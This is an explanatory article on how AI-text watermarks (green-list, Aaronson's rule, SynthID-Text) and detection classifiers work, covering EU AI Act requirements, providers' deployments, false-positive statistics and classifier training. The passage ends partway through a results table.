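# Classifiers for Watermarked and AI-Written Text: How They Are Trained and Whether They Work Across Language-Model Families

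## What does it mean to detect watermarked or AI-written text?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. There are two ways to check whether a model wrote a passage. The company that runs the model can plant a hidden statistical pattern in its output, called a text watermark, and look for that pattern later. An outsider without access to the company's secrets can instead examine the passage for habits of style that distinguish machine writing from human writing. The press calls both methods "AI detection", but the first tests for a particular watermark, while the second tests whether the text resembles machine writing. Whether a detector that works on one company's models also works on another's depends on which of these it tests for.

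### How a model picks words, and where a watermark enters

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that each have a number in a fixed list. A component called the tokenizer cuts text into these tokens. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, uses the rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of a word, so 200 tokens make roughly 150 words. Developers build their own tokenizers, so "overcast" may be one token for one model and two for another. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a design and usually a tokenizer, such as Meta's LLaMA models or those of the French company Mistral. The generator is the model that wrote the text under test.

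At each step, the generator computes a probability for every token in its list. The software around it then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example "The weather today was cold and" in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). "Sugary" is very unlikely to come next. "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely and mean much the same here, and a random number determines which one is used.

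Entropy measures how unpredictable such a draw is. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that "overcast" has a probability of 0.5 and "grey" and "windy" have 0.25 each. The entropy is then 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits. In a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work and has reached "Principia", the next token is almost certain to be "Mathematica". If its probability is 0.99 and one alternative has the remaining 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

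A watermark is added when the software randomly chooses each next word. Instead of an ordinary random number, the software uses one computed from a secret number, called the key, and the last few words of the text. Anyone who holds the key can repeat that calculation on a finished text and check whether the words match it more often than they would by chance. Anthropic compares this to a board game whose players take their dice rolls from the digits of pi. The moves look random and the game plays the same, but someone who knows pi and sees the full list of moves can work out where they came from.

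Other designs use the key to make certain tokens slightly more likely before the next token is drawn. A watermark is called distortion-free if, averaged over random keys, it leaves the probability of any single response unchanged. In all these designs, the pattern is in the word choices, so it survives copying and pasting. The watermark also needs entropy, meaning more than one plausible next token. In a factual answer, a sum or most computer code, there is often only one plausible token, so the key can't affect the choice. Light proofreading also leaves little room for a watermark, because nearly all the words are the original writer's.

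### Two questions about one letter

Watermarked text is output that a model produced with its watermark on, and unmarked text is output from the same model with the watermark off. The two detection tasks are to tell watermarked text from unmarked text and to tell AI-written text from human-written text.

Text can be AI-written without being watermarked. Suppose a resident types a two-line request into a LLaMA model on a home computer, with no watermark running, and sends the town council the resulting 300-word letter about a cancelled bus route. A watermark detector that finds nothing in the letter has worked correctly, even though an AI wrote it.

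If the resident had used Claude with its watermark on, the answer to both questions would be yes, though only a detector with Anthropic's key could establish the first. Anthropic states that its key cannot show whether a different AI wrote a text, even if the text carries that AI's watermark, or confirm that a human wrote it. If the resident had instead written the letter in Spanish and asked Claude to translate it into English, the translation would carry the watermark because Claude chose every English word, but the argument about the bus route would still be the resident's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* raised this problem for press offices that use Claude only to tidy, format or translate their staff's writing.

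The distinction also matters when training a detector. If the watermarked and unmarked texts come from the same model, they share its vocabulary and common phrases, and the watermark is the only systematic difference between them. If the unmarked texts are replaced with human writing, a detector can score very well by learning to recognise machine prose without learning to recognise the watermark. A high score at separating watermarked text from human text is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises watermarks.

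### Four kinds of detector

A *statistical watermark test* uses the key to work out which tokens the watermark favoured at each position, then measures how closely the text matches them. The result can be expressed as the probability that unmarked text would match this well by chance.

A *watermark classifier* is a model trained on labelled examples of watermarked and unmarked text, without access to the watermark's key. It can succeed only if the watermark leaves some regularity in the words that is detectable without the key.

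An *AI-text classifier* also learns from labelled examples, but the labels mark text as AI-written or human-written, whether or not it is watermarked. Anthropic names the commercial service Pangram as a detector that works without the key, and says such services can pick up tells such as frequent use of the word "quietly".

A *zero-shot detector* uses an existing language model, the scoring model, to compute the probability of each token in a text, and needs no training on labelled examples. It relies on machine and human text having different patterns of probability, for instance because a model tends to pick tokens to which models assign high probability.

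| Detector | Question it answers | What it must have |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical watermark test | Does the text carry this particular watermark? | The key and the generator's tokenizer |
| Watermark classifier | Is the text watermarked or unmarked? | Labelled watermarked and unmarked text |
| AI-text classifier | Did an AI or a person write it? | Labelled AI-written and human-written text |
| Zero-shot detector | Did an AI or a person write it? | A scoring model |

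The tokenizer is in the first row because the key acts on token numbers, so a tester who splits the text into different tokens will recompute the wrong choices. In many designs, though, the tester does not need the generator itself, so the test takes little compute.

A provider can also identify its model's text without a detector of this sort, by storing everything the model writes and looking up suspicious texts later. Hamamoto (2026), in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, rates this method as reliable but very bad for privacy.

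### How to read a detector's score

All four kinds of detector produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as flagged. Here is an invented result for a detector that has examined 2,000 texts from one model:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 watermarked texts | 700 | 300 |
| 1,000 unmarked texts | 10 | 990 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of target texts that the detector catches, here 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Accuracy is the share of all texts that it sorts correctly, here 1,690 out of 2,000, or 84.5%. Lowering the threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR, so researchers often fix the FPR first and then report the TPR. This detector has a TPR of 70% at 1% FPR.

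Accuracy depends heavily on the share of texts that are watermarked. If the same detector checks 10,000 texts, of which only 100 are watermarked, it catches 70 of those and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900. Most of its 169 flags are therefore false. Its accuracy is still 98.7%, slightly below the 99% that a detector would get by never flagging anything.

A fourth measure, the AUROC, does away with the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen target text scores higher than a randomly chosen other text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector ranks texts the wrong way round, which can happen when a detector meets text unlike anything in its training. (The name, "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", comes from a graph of TPR against FPR at every possible threshold.)

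A detector with a high AUROC can still make the errors that matter to someone facing an accusation. Suppose 5% of human texts score higher than every AI text, and the other 95% score lower. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold strict enough to hold the FPR to 1% is above the scores of all the AI texts, so the detector catches none of them.

The false positive rate (FPR) also depends on which "other" texts the researchers used. A watermark detector may flag human essays and unmarked output from the generator at different rates, so an FPR measured on one may not apply to both.

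### What European law requires

For years watermarks were mainly a research subject, with Google as the large exception. That changed in 2026 because of Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat these as two separate duties, so a company that marks its text but offers no means of detection has not complied.

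The law also requires solutions to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as is technically feasible. Under the Commission's guidelines, an *effective* solution can find the provider's own marks and lets people distinguish the provider's AI content. A *reliable* one does so accurately in ordinary conditions across the full range of the system's output, and a *robust* one continues to do so after common alterations and deliberate attacks. *Interoperable* solutions work across different providers' systems, whichever marking technique each provider uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

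The European Commission's guidelines exclude from the marking duty very short outputs (such as single words and captions), source code, and messages that pass only between machines. They also exempt standard editing, which includes grammar correction and AI translation, but summaries and substantial rewrites must be marked. Anthropic watermarks translations, which is more than the guidelines require.

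The Act does not prescribe watermarks, and a provider could in principle comply by other means. A voluntary code of practice on how to comply calls in most cases for at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata plus a watermark, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so its marking depends mainly on the watermark, which the code requires except in passages under 200 tokens. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, notes that the code is the only EU-wide framework the Commission has endorsed for showing compliance, and that companies that do not join may expect closer scrutiny.

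The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, and Paul, Weiss gives 2 February 2027 as the date for making watermark detection interoperable. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The February date matters for detection across model families because the Commission wants an industry-standard detector that works for every provider, and accepts each company's own tool only until one exists. Such a detector would cover several families by agreement between their makers, so it would not depend on whether a classifier trained on one family works on another.

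### Who watermarks text, and who may check

Google added SynthID-Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to its Gemini chatbot in 2024. Information Age reports that Google now watermarks most of its AI-generated text this way. Google has also released the code (InfoQ, 2026), so other developers can watermark their own models and test the output with their own keys. They still can't check text from Gemini, because that requires the key Google uses for it.

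In August 2026, Anthropic announced its watermark, a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic applies it worldwide because it has no durable way yet to limit it to one region. At first the watermark covered only new models, but by early December the table in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models, going back to Claude Opus 3. The watermark also appears when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic warns that text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes temperature, top_p or top_k, the settings that reshape or cut down the list of probabilities before the model draws the next token. A researcher who collects text from these models under unusual settings could therefore label unwatermarked text as watermarked.

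OpenAI followed on 5 October 2026 with its own method, textGrain. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations, and the company's plan is narrower than Anthropic's. Eligible users of ChatGPT and of Codex, its coding agent, were to receive watermarked text "over the coming weeks", but only in the EU. Developers anywhere who build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on for selected models, but it is off by default. Rijo reports that textGrain did at least as well as the other methods in OpenAI's own comparisons, including SynthID-Text, though OpenAI gave no figures. When Hamamoto updated his survey of providers on 6 November, he could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

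Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets the general public test a text. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations, and for some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides case by case, giving the risk of false positives and missed watermarks as a reason for the restriction. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, a newsroom might qualify, but a positive result would not establish who wrote the text or how much a person had edited it. These restrictions seem hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, which describe means of detection open to anyone who might come across the content, though both companies' access lists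 follow the code of practice.

A teacher or editor with a doubtful text usually has no key and no access to anyone who holds one. They also cannot know in advance which model to suspect. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, but Hamamoto points out that signing does not mean an organisation has shipped a watermark, and that xAI, the maker of Grok, was not on the list as of 24 September. Models that people download and run themselves are even harder to cover, because no one can practically force a watermark onto a copy that somebody else controls.

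## How does a statistical watermark test work?

A company that holds the key to its watermark can test a text without training examples, because it can calculate how text written without the key would score. The calculation depends on how the watermark chooses tokens.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SynthID-Text, divides such a watermark into three parts. One part produces a random seed for each token, another uses the seed to choose the token, and a scoring function later measures how well the tokens and seeds agree. The seed is usually computed by applying a hash function to the key and the last few tokens, so it looks random but is always the same for the same input. Using more preceding tokens makes seeds repeat less often, but changing one word then changes the seeds of more of the tokens that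 follow.

### The green-list watermark

The simplest of the well-known designs comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each token, the software takes these steps:

1. It hashes the preceding token, or the last few, with the key to get a seed.
2. It uses the seed to colour a random fraction γ of the vocabulary green and the rest red.
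3. It adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token, then converts the scores into probabilities.
4. It draws the next token from these altered probabilities.

Adding δ to a token's raw score multiplies its weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. In the earlier weather example, "overcast" had a probability of 0.5, and "grey" and "windy" had 0.25 each. If only "grey" is green, its probability rises to 0.71. Adding δ has little effect when the model is almost certain of the next token. If "Mathematica" has a probability of 0.99 and is red, it still comes next 93% of the time, even when the only alternative is green.

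Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens. With half the vocabulary green, 16 tokens are enough to detect the watermark confidently, but the model may be unable to write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" is red. The softer version avoids this problem but still alters the model's probabilities, so it is not distortion-free.

To test a text of T tokens, the tester recomputes the green list at every position and counts the green tokens, G. A writer without the key picks a green token with probability γ each time, so the expected count is γT and its standard deviation is √(Tγ(1−γ)). The test statistic is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that expectation:

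z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose a 200-token text has 80 green tokens and γ is 0.25. For text written without the key, the expected count is 50 and the standard deviation is 6.12, so z is 30 / 6.12, or about 4.9. The p-value is the probability that such a text would score at least this high. Under the normal approximation, it is about 5 in 10 million.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, with half the vocabulary green and δ set to 2. They had the model continue about 500 news-like texts for 200 tokens each and set the threshold at z = 4, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. The continuations averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance, and the test caught 98.4% of them. It caught all of the three-quarters with the highest entropy. One text it missed was a hockey report full of dates and times,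 which left the model little choice of wording. In another, the model closely copied an existing sports article, and z was −1.1.

### Aaronson's rule

A watermark can also leave the probabilities alone and replace only the random draw. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson designed a scheme of this kind while on leave at OpenAI and described it in November 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a number u between 0 and 1. It then outputs the token with the highest u^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token.

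Suppose the key gives "overcast" a u of 0.6, "grey" 0.9 and "windy" 0.3. Their values are 0.6² = 0.36, 0.9⁴ = 0.66 and 0.3⁴ = 0.008, so the software writes "grey". The software can choose an unlikely token, but only if its u is very close to 1.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) proves that, averaged over random keys, the watermark chooses each token with exactly the probability p that the model gave it. The chosen token has the largest u^(1/p), which means it also has the smallest −ln(u)/p. For a random u, −ln(u)/p behaves like the waiting time for a bus that arrives at random at an average rate of p. When several buses run at different rates, the chance that a given one comes first is its rate divided by the total rate. The rates here are probabilities that add up to 1, so each token's chance of being chosen is p.

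The detection score adds up −ln(1 − u) over the tokens in the text. Without the watermark, each token contributes 1 on average. With it, the chosen tokens tend to have high values of u, and the average contribution rises as the token's probability falls. The formulas of Fernandez and colleagues give an average of 1 for a token with a probability of 1, the same as without the watermark, 1.5 for a probability of 0.5, and 2.08 for 0.25.

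In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson writes that OpenAI never deployed his method, partly because the company feared that customers would leave for a competitor. He describes the SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini as extremely similar to his.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. In Dathathri and colleagues' three-round example, the seed gives every token in the vocabulary three random bits, one for each round. The software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, possibly with repeats. It pairs them at random and keeps the candidate with the higher first bit in each pair, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the four winners and compares their second bits, and compares the last two candidates on their third. The overall winner becomes the next token.

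Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion candidates per token if the software played every match. It can instead calculate what each round does to the probabilities. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula for one round:

new p = p × (1 + g − r)

Here g is the token's bit for the round and r is the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. If only "grey" has a 1, then r is 0.25 and the probability of "grey" rises from 0.25 to 0.25 × 1.75 = 0.44. Under other keys "grey" has a 0 and its probability falls, so its average over all keys stays at 0.25. Matches between two candidates preserve this average, while larger matches strengthen the watermark but distort the probabilities.

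The basic score is the average of all the bits for the text's tokens. Without the watermark, each bit is a fair coin toss, so the average should be close to 0.5. A 200-token text with 30 rounds has 6,000 bits, and the standard deviation of their average is 0.0065. An average of 0.53 or higher would arise by chance in about two of every million texts.

More rounds add evidence, but each adds less than the one before because earlier rounds have reduced the freedom in the choice of token. One measure of that freedom is the chance that two independent draws give the same token, which is higher when there is less freedom. In the weather example, one tournament round raises this chance from 0.375 to 0.43 on average over all keys. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem that this chance rises unless the model was already certain.

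*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that a score catches more watermarked text at the same false-positive rate when it gives more weight to the early rounds, because they carry the most evidence. *TextSeal* (2026) calculates the mean and variance of this weighted score directly. It avoids SynthID-Text's optional trained scorer because that scorer does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

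| Watermark | What each token adds to the score | Total for T tokens written without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 1 if green, 0 if red | Binomial distribution, mean γT |
| Aaronson's rule | −ln(1 − u) | Gamma distribution, mean T |
| SynthID-Text, m rounds | The number of its m bits that are 1 | Binomial distribution, mean mT/2 |

### Why length and entropy matter

The surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the number of tokens, T, while the random variation grows only with √T. If 40% of the tokens are green where chance would give 25%, z is 2.4 for 50 tokens, 4.9 for 200 and 9.8 for 800.

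Entropy determines the size of the surplus. If the text is more predictable and only 32.5% of its tokens are green, the surplus is half as large, and the text must be four times as long to reach the same z. Aaronson explained on the podcast AXRP (2023) that he had proved a general version for his own scheme, in which the number of tokens needed grows with (1/entropy²) × log(1/α). Here entropy is the average per token, and α is the error rate the tester will accept. Reducing α from 1% to one in a million only triples the length needed, whereas halving the entropy quadruples it.

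For the green list, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure spike entropy, the sum of p / (1 + cp) over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability and c is a constant that depends on γ and δ. It is lowest when one token has all the probability and highest when the probability is spread evenly. They prove that the expected number of green tokens is at least a minimum proportional to the average spike entropy. In their OPT-1.3B experiment, the average spike entropy was 0.807, which gives a minimum of 142.2 green tokens, and the actual average was 159.5.

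The same watermark can therefore be harder to detect in one model's text than in another's, even if the tester has the right key for both. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further. Entropy also depends on the prompt and the temperature setting, since a low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely.

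### How the false-positive rate can be set in advance

A trained classifier's false-positive rate has to be measured on sample texts, and it may change when the writers or subjects do. A statistical watermark test avoids this in principle because its randomness comes from the key. If the key is chosen at random and the writer had no access to it, each token has the same chance γ of being green, whether the text is a Spanish poem, a legal contract or unmarked chatbot output. The tester can therefore calculate the distribution of scores and choose a threshold before seeing any examples. In theory, the false-positive rate is also the same for human writing as for unmarked chatbot output.

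The formula for z approximates the count of green tokens as normally distributed. Fernandez and colleagues replace this with exact calculations, using the binomial distribution for the green list and the gamma distribution for Aaronson's score. The difference can be large. In the example with 80 green tokens out of 200, the exact p-value is about 2.2 in a million, more than four times the normal estimate. The error is worse for short texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues open their paper with a passage in which 28 of 36 tokens are green, and give the probability of this happening by chance as about 6 in 100 trillion. The exact binomial figure is about 5 in 100 billion, which is still overwhelming evidence of a watermark but nearly 800 times the probability they give.

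This kind of error matters more near the threshold. Under the normal distribution, a threshold of z = 3.09 should give a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, found that short texts needed a threshold closer to 4 to reach that rate.

### When the guarantee fails

The calculation also assumes that each token is an independent random trial, which isn't true of repeated text. If "Obama" is green after "Barack" once, it is green every time that pair appears. Suppose one repeated pair accounts for 100 of the 200 tokens in a table. With γ at 0.25, a quarter of all possible keys make all 100 green. About 25 of the other tokens would also be green, giving a z of about 12 even if a person typed the table.

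Fernandez and colleagues measured false positives on 100,000 unmarked Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens each. They tested every text with ten keys, which gave a million results for each watermark and window length. Ordinary z-tests produced far more false positives than the theory predicted. One text, an entry on a genus of insects followed by a long run of formatting tokens, had a p-value of 10⁻²¹.

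The test can correct for repetition by counting each combination of preceding tokens and current token only once. When Fernandez and colleagues did this and used the exact distributions, the measured rates matched the theory, except that they were slightly too high when the seed did not depend on the preceding tokens. Counting this way shrinks the sample, but repeated phrases usually have low entropy and so carry little evidence. A longer window of preceding tokens also reduces repetition, but it would have to be much longer than eight tokens to make the uncorrected test reliable, and editing would then damage the watermark more easily.

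Ordinary literature also contains repetition. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from *The Great Gatsby*, *Moby-Dick* and *Julius Caesar*. The paper also justifies discarding repeats by proving that, for Aaronson's watermark, if an optimal detection rule exists under the paper's assumptions, it ignores repeated scores.

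Running several tests on the same text also raises the risk of a false accusation. Suppose a provider gives each of its 10,000 users a separate key and checks a text against all of them. If each test has a false-positive rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one false match is about 1%. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) derives a limit on false positives that rises with the number of keys and falls with the length of the text.

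Trying several tokenizers also raises the false-positive rate. In *ByteMark*, Wang and Li (2026) tested texts with six tokenizers and found that false positives rose almost as much as they would for six independent tests. Six independent tests at 1% each would wrongly flag 5.9% of unwatermarked texts. A tester can keep the overall rate at 1% by running each test at 1% divided by the number of tests, but each test then needs stronger evidence to flag a text. Using only the wrong tokenizer mainly causes missed watermarks.

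A provider also uses one key for millions of texts, whereas the theoretical false-positive rate is an average over random keys. If the provider's key makes "the" green after "of", and the window is one token long, much English writing will score slightly higher than expected. Counting the pair once per text reduces this effect but does not remove it. It is therefore sensible to check the deployed key on real human writing. Wang and Li could calculate exact thresholds for their watermark, but they used human texts to set the thresholds in their experiments.

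A correct match can still mislead, as with the letter that Claude only translated. Someone who obtains the key can also put the watermark in text that the provider's model didn't write. In his AXRP interview, Aaronson gave this as a reason to keep the key secret, although publishing it would let anyone run the test.

### How much evidence the standard scores miss

A valid test can still miss watermarked text that a better score would detect. The ideal score would give more weight to matches where the model had more freedom, but this requires the probability of each token when the model wrote it. Fernandez and colleagues tried such a score for Aaronson's watermark. It produced extremely small p-values on unedited text, but any edit eliminated the advantage, because the recalculated probabilities depend on all the preceding words. Recalculating them also requires the original prompt, which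 a tester rarely has. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) derives the score that performs best in the worst case when the probabilities are unknown. The resulting scores matched or beat the existing ones.

The tester can also convert each token's score into a p-value instead of adding the scores together. In text written without the key, these p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a goodness-of-fit test measures any departure from that even spread. The chi-squared test, for example, sorts the p-values into equal bins and compares the number in each with the number expected, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative shares. A sum can miss such departures because a surplus in one part of the range may cancel a shortage in another.

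*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of these tests with the best existing score for each of three watermarks. The experiments used two OPT models and Llama 3.1-8B, with 1,000 prompts from each of two datasets. The table shows the share of watermarked texts that each detector missed at a target false-positive rate of 1%. These texts were 400-token continuations of web documents. The Anderson–Darling test is similar to Kolmogorov–Smirnov but gives more weight to the extremes of the distribution.

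| Watermark | Temperature | Best standard score | Anderson–Darling | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's rule | 0.3 | 15.1% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Aaronson's rule | 0.7 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SynthID-Text | 0.3 | 44.4% | 24.5% | 10.4% |
| SynthID-Text | 0.7 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The gains were less consistent at 200 tokens. For Aaronson's watermark at a temperature of 0.3, the best standard score missed 18.5% of texts. The chi-squared test did no better, and Watson's test, another of the eight, missed 36.8%. A tester who chose the best of the eight after seeing the results would overstate the benefit. He et al. left out the green list because its scores have only two values, so the count of green tokens already contains everything a goodness-of-fit test could use.

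The large improvement from goodness-of-fit tests at low temperature seems to come mostly from repetition. A model at low temperature often repeats itself, and each repeat adds the same score again, which makes the distribution of scores uneven in a way the tests can detect. When He and colleagues removed the repeated scores from 200-token texts, the goodness-of-fit tests lost some of their power and performed about as well as the standard scores.

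That is a weak basis for an accusation, because people repeat themselves too. On 1,000 human texts, the tests' false-positive rates stayed between 0.4% and 1.5%, but these were ordinary web documents, not the lists and tables that caused trouble on Wikipedia. Cai and colleagues warn that gaining power from repetition weakens control over false positives. The improvement at a temperature of 0.7 is easier to trust, since repetition is less common there, but the standard scores already missed few of those texts.

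## How is a classifier trained to recognise watermarked or AI-written text?

A tester without the watermark key can't calculate how unmarked text would score, but can collect texts of known origin and adjust a model until it sorts them correctly. Watermark classifiers and AI-text classifiers are both trained this way. They differ only in their training texts, which determine what each classifier learns to recognise.

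### The recipe

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2024), in *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models*, give a compact example. Their watermark is a green-list design in which the topic of the prompt determines the green list. To find out whether a classifier could recognise it without the key, they followed these steps:

1. *Collect prompts.* They took the first 100 tokens of documents from C4, a public collection of web text.
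2. *Produce both classes.* The generator continued 1,000 prompts with the watermark on and 1,000 other prompts with it off, writing about 200 tokens each time.
3. *Set test data aside.* Another 500 prompts supplied 500 watermarked and 500 unmarked texts for the final test.
4. *Encode the text.* BERT, a Google language model that reads a whole text at once instead of continuing it, turned each text into a list of 768 numbers.
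5. *Add a classification head.* This small final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score s. It then converts s into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), that the text is watermarked.
6. *Adjust the weights.* Training made three passes through the 2,000 texts, 16 at a time, and changed the weights of BERT and the head after each batch to reduce the error.

The usual measure of error is the binary cross-entropy. For N texts it is

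L = −(1/N) × Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Here y is 1 for a watermarked text and 0 for an unmarked one, so only one of the two terms is nonzero for each text. A watermarked text with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one with p = 0.1 adds 2.30. The slope of a text's loss with respect to its score s is p − y, which is −0.1 for the first text and −0.9 for the second, so the second has nine times the effect on the weights.

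The classifier sorted 80% to 83% of the test texts correctly when the generator was Meta's OPT-6.7B, and 99% when it was Google's Gemma-7B.

The last step is to choose a threshold. Many programs flag a text when p exceeds 0.5, but Plyler, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTRA*, call that value arbitrary. When they deploy AI-text classifiers, they choose the false positive rate they want and set the threshold on web pages from before the release of GPT-2 in 2019, which are almost certainly human. A watermark classifier would also need unmarked AI text for this step. The texts must be new to the classifier, because it would make too few errors on its training examples. There must also be many of them, because with 500 unmarked texts a false positive rate of 1% means only five errors, and chance would typically move that count by about two in either direction.

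The proportion of AI-written texts in the training data affects the classifier's probabilities. About 97% of the texts in RAID, a large public dataset, are AI-written, so Plyler and colleagues discarded surplus texts until the classes were equal in size. A classifier trained this way gives probabilities that assume half of all texts are AI-written. If only 1% of the texts a teacher checks are AI-written, a p of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of about 8%, even when the classifier's probabilities are accurate for balanced data.

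### Words, embeddings or probabilities

Fine-tuning an encoder, as in the recipe above, is the most common design. The encoder is often RoBERTa, Meta's retrained version of BERT. It takes the text itself as input, so it can use almost any pattern that separates the classes, including patterns unrelated to AI or watermarks.

A design that takes less compute does not train the encoder. An existing model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and training adjusts only a small network on top. But most embeddings place texts with similar meanings close together, so they may lose the exact word choices that carry a watermark. Some of the pattern can survive. In *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking* (2023), a four-layer network using OpenAI's embeddings separated watermarked from unmarked text with 71% accuracy.

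SENTRA classifies a text using only the probabilities of its tokens. Two scoring models, Falcon-7B and its instruction-following version, compute how probable each token is given the tokens before it. Each token is then represented by a pair of numbers, the negative logarithms of its two probabilities. A network with 57 million weights turns the sequence of pairs into a summary of the text, which a classification head uses to compute the answer. The Falcon models stay fixed during training, and they must share a tokenizer so that their two sequences line up. Comparing the two models helped in a test on one dataset, where removing either one reduced the AUROC from 0.928 to below 0.90.

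Before training the network on labelled texts, Plyler and colleagues trained it on 600,000 unlabelled web texts to match each text's sequence of probabilities to RoBERTa's representation of the same text. This extra step raised the average AUROC from 0.909 to 0.925 on RAID, but by less than 0.005 in the other three evaluations.

The table compares the three designs on AI and human text. The test texts in the first three results columns came from a domain, such as news or recipes, that was absent from training, and those in the last column came from a generator that was absent from training. The embedding classifier here used embeddings designed to capture writing style and labelled each text according to its ten nearest labelled neighbours.

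| Average AUROC | RAID, new domain | M4GT, new domain | MAGE, new domain | MAGE, new generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.909 | 0.882 | 0.883 | 0.871 |
| Style embeddings | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.764 | 0.804 |
| SENTRA | 0.925 | 0.930 | 0.942 | 0.936 |

SENTRA's lead on new generators comes largely from its consistency. RoBERTa did better on three of the seven generators, including versions of BLOOM and OPT. On three others, RoBERTa's results had standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3 in AUROC between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so a single run could have produced an excellent detector or a useless one. The comparison did not include watermarks, so we can't tell from it which design would recognise them best.

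### Classifying a text by rewriting it

Hao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rewrite*, built a classifier on a different observation: a language model asked to improve a text tends to change human writing more than AI writing. They gave each text to Llama-3-8B with an instruction such as "Refine this for me please". They then counted the fewest character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original into the rewrite, and divided by the length of the longer version:

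D = edits / max(length of original, length of rewrite)

A D of 0 means the model changed nothing. In one example, the standard Llama model's rewrite of a human sentence about falling poverty had a D of 0.69, and its rewrite of GPT-4o's version had a D of 0.58. That gap is small, and the best cutoff between human and AI text varies between subjects, so Hao and colleagues trained the rewriter to leave AI text unchanged and to change human text. After this training, D was 0.53 for the human sentence and 0 for GPT-4o's.

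The number of edits changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Hao and colleagues instead used the cross-entropy of the original text under the rewriting model, which is low when the model is likely to reproduce the text word for word. Training lowers this loss for AI text and raises it for human text. Raising it without limit can ruin the model, so they set a cutoff and stopped training on any text that was already on the correct side. The cutoff improved the average AUROC from 0.856 to 0.901.

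Their dataset had 200 human paragraphs from each of 21 domains, plus rewrites of every paragraph by four models, so all the AI-written examples were based on human text. For comparison, they trained the same Llama model directly as a classifier. They then tested everything on M4, a dataset with other generators and longer texts.

| Detector | AUROC on own test set | AUROC on M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct classifier | 0.977 | 0.143 |
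| Direct classifier, fewer trainable weights | 0.802 | 0.345 |
| Rewriter without training | 0.797 | 0.693 |
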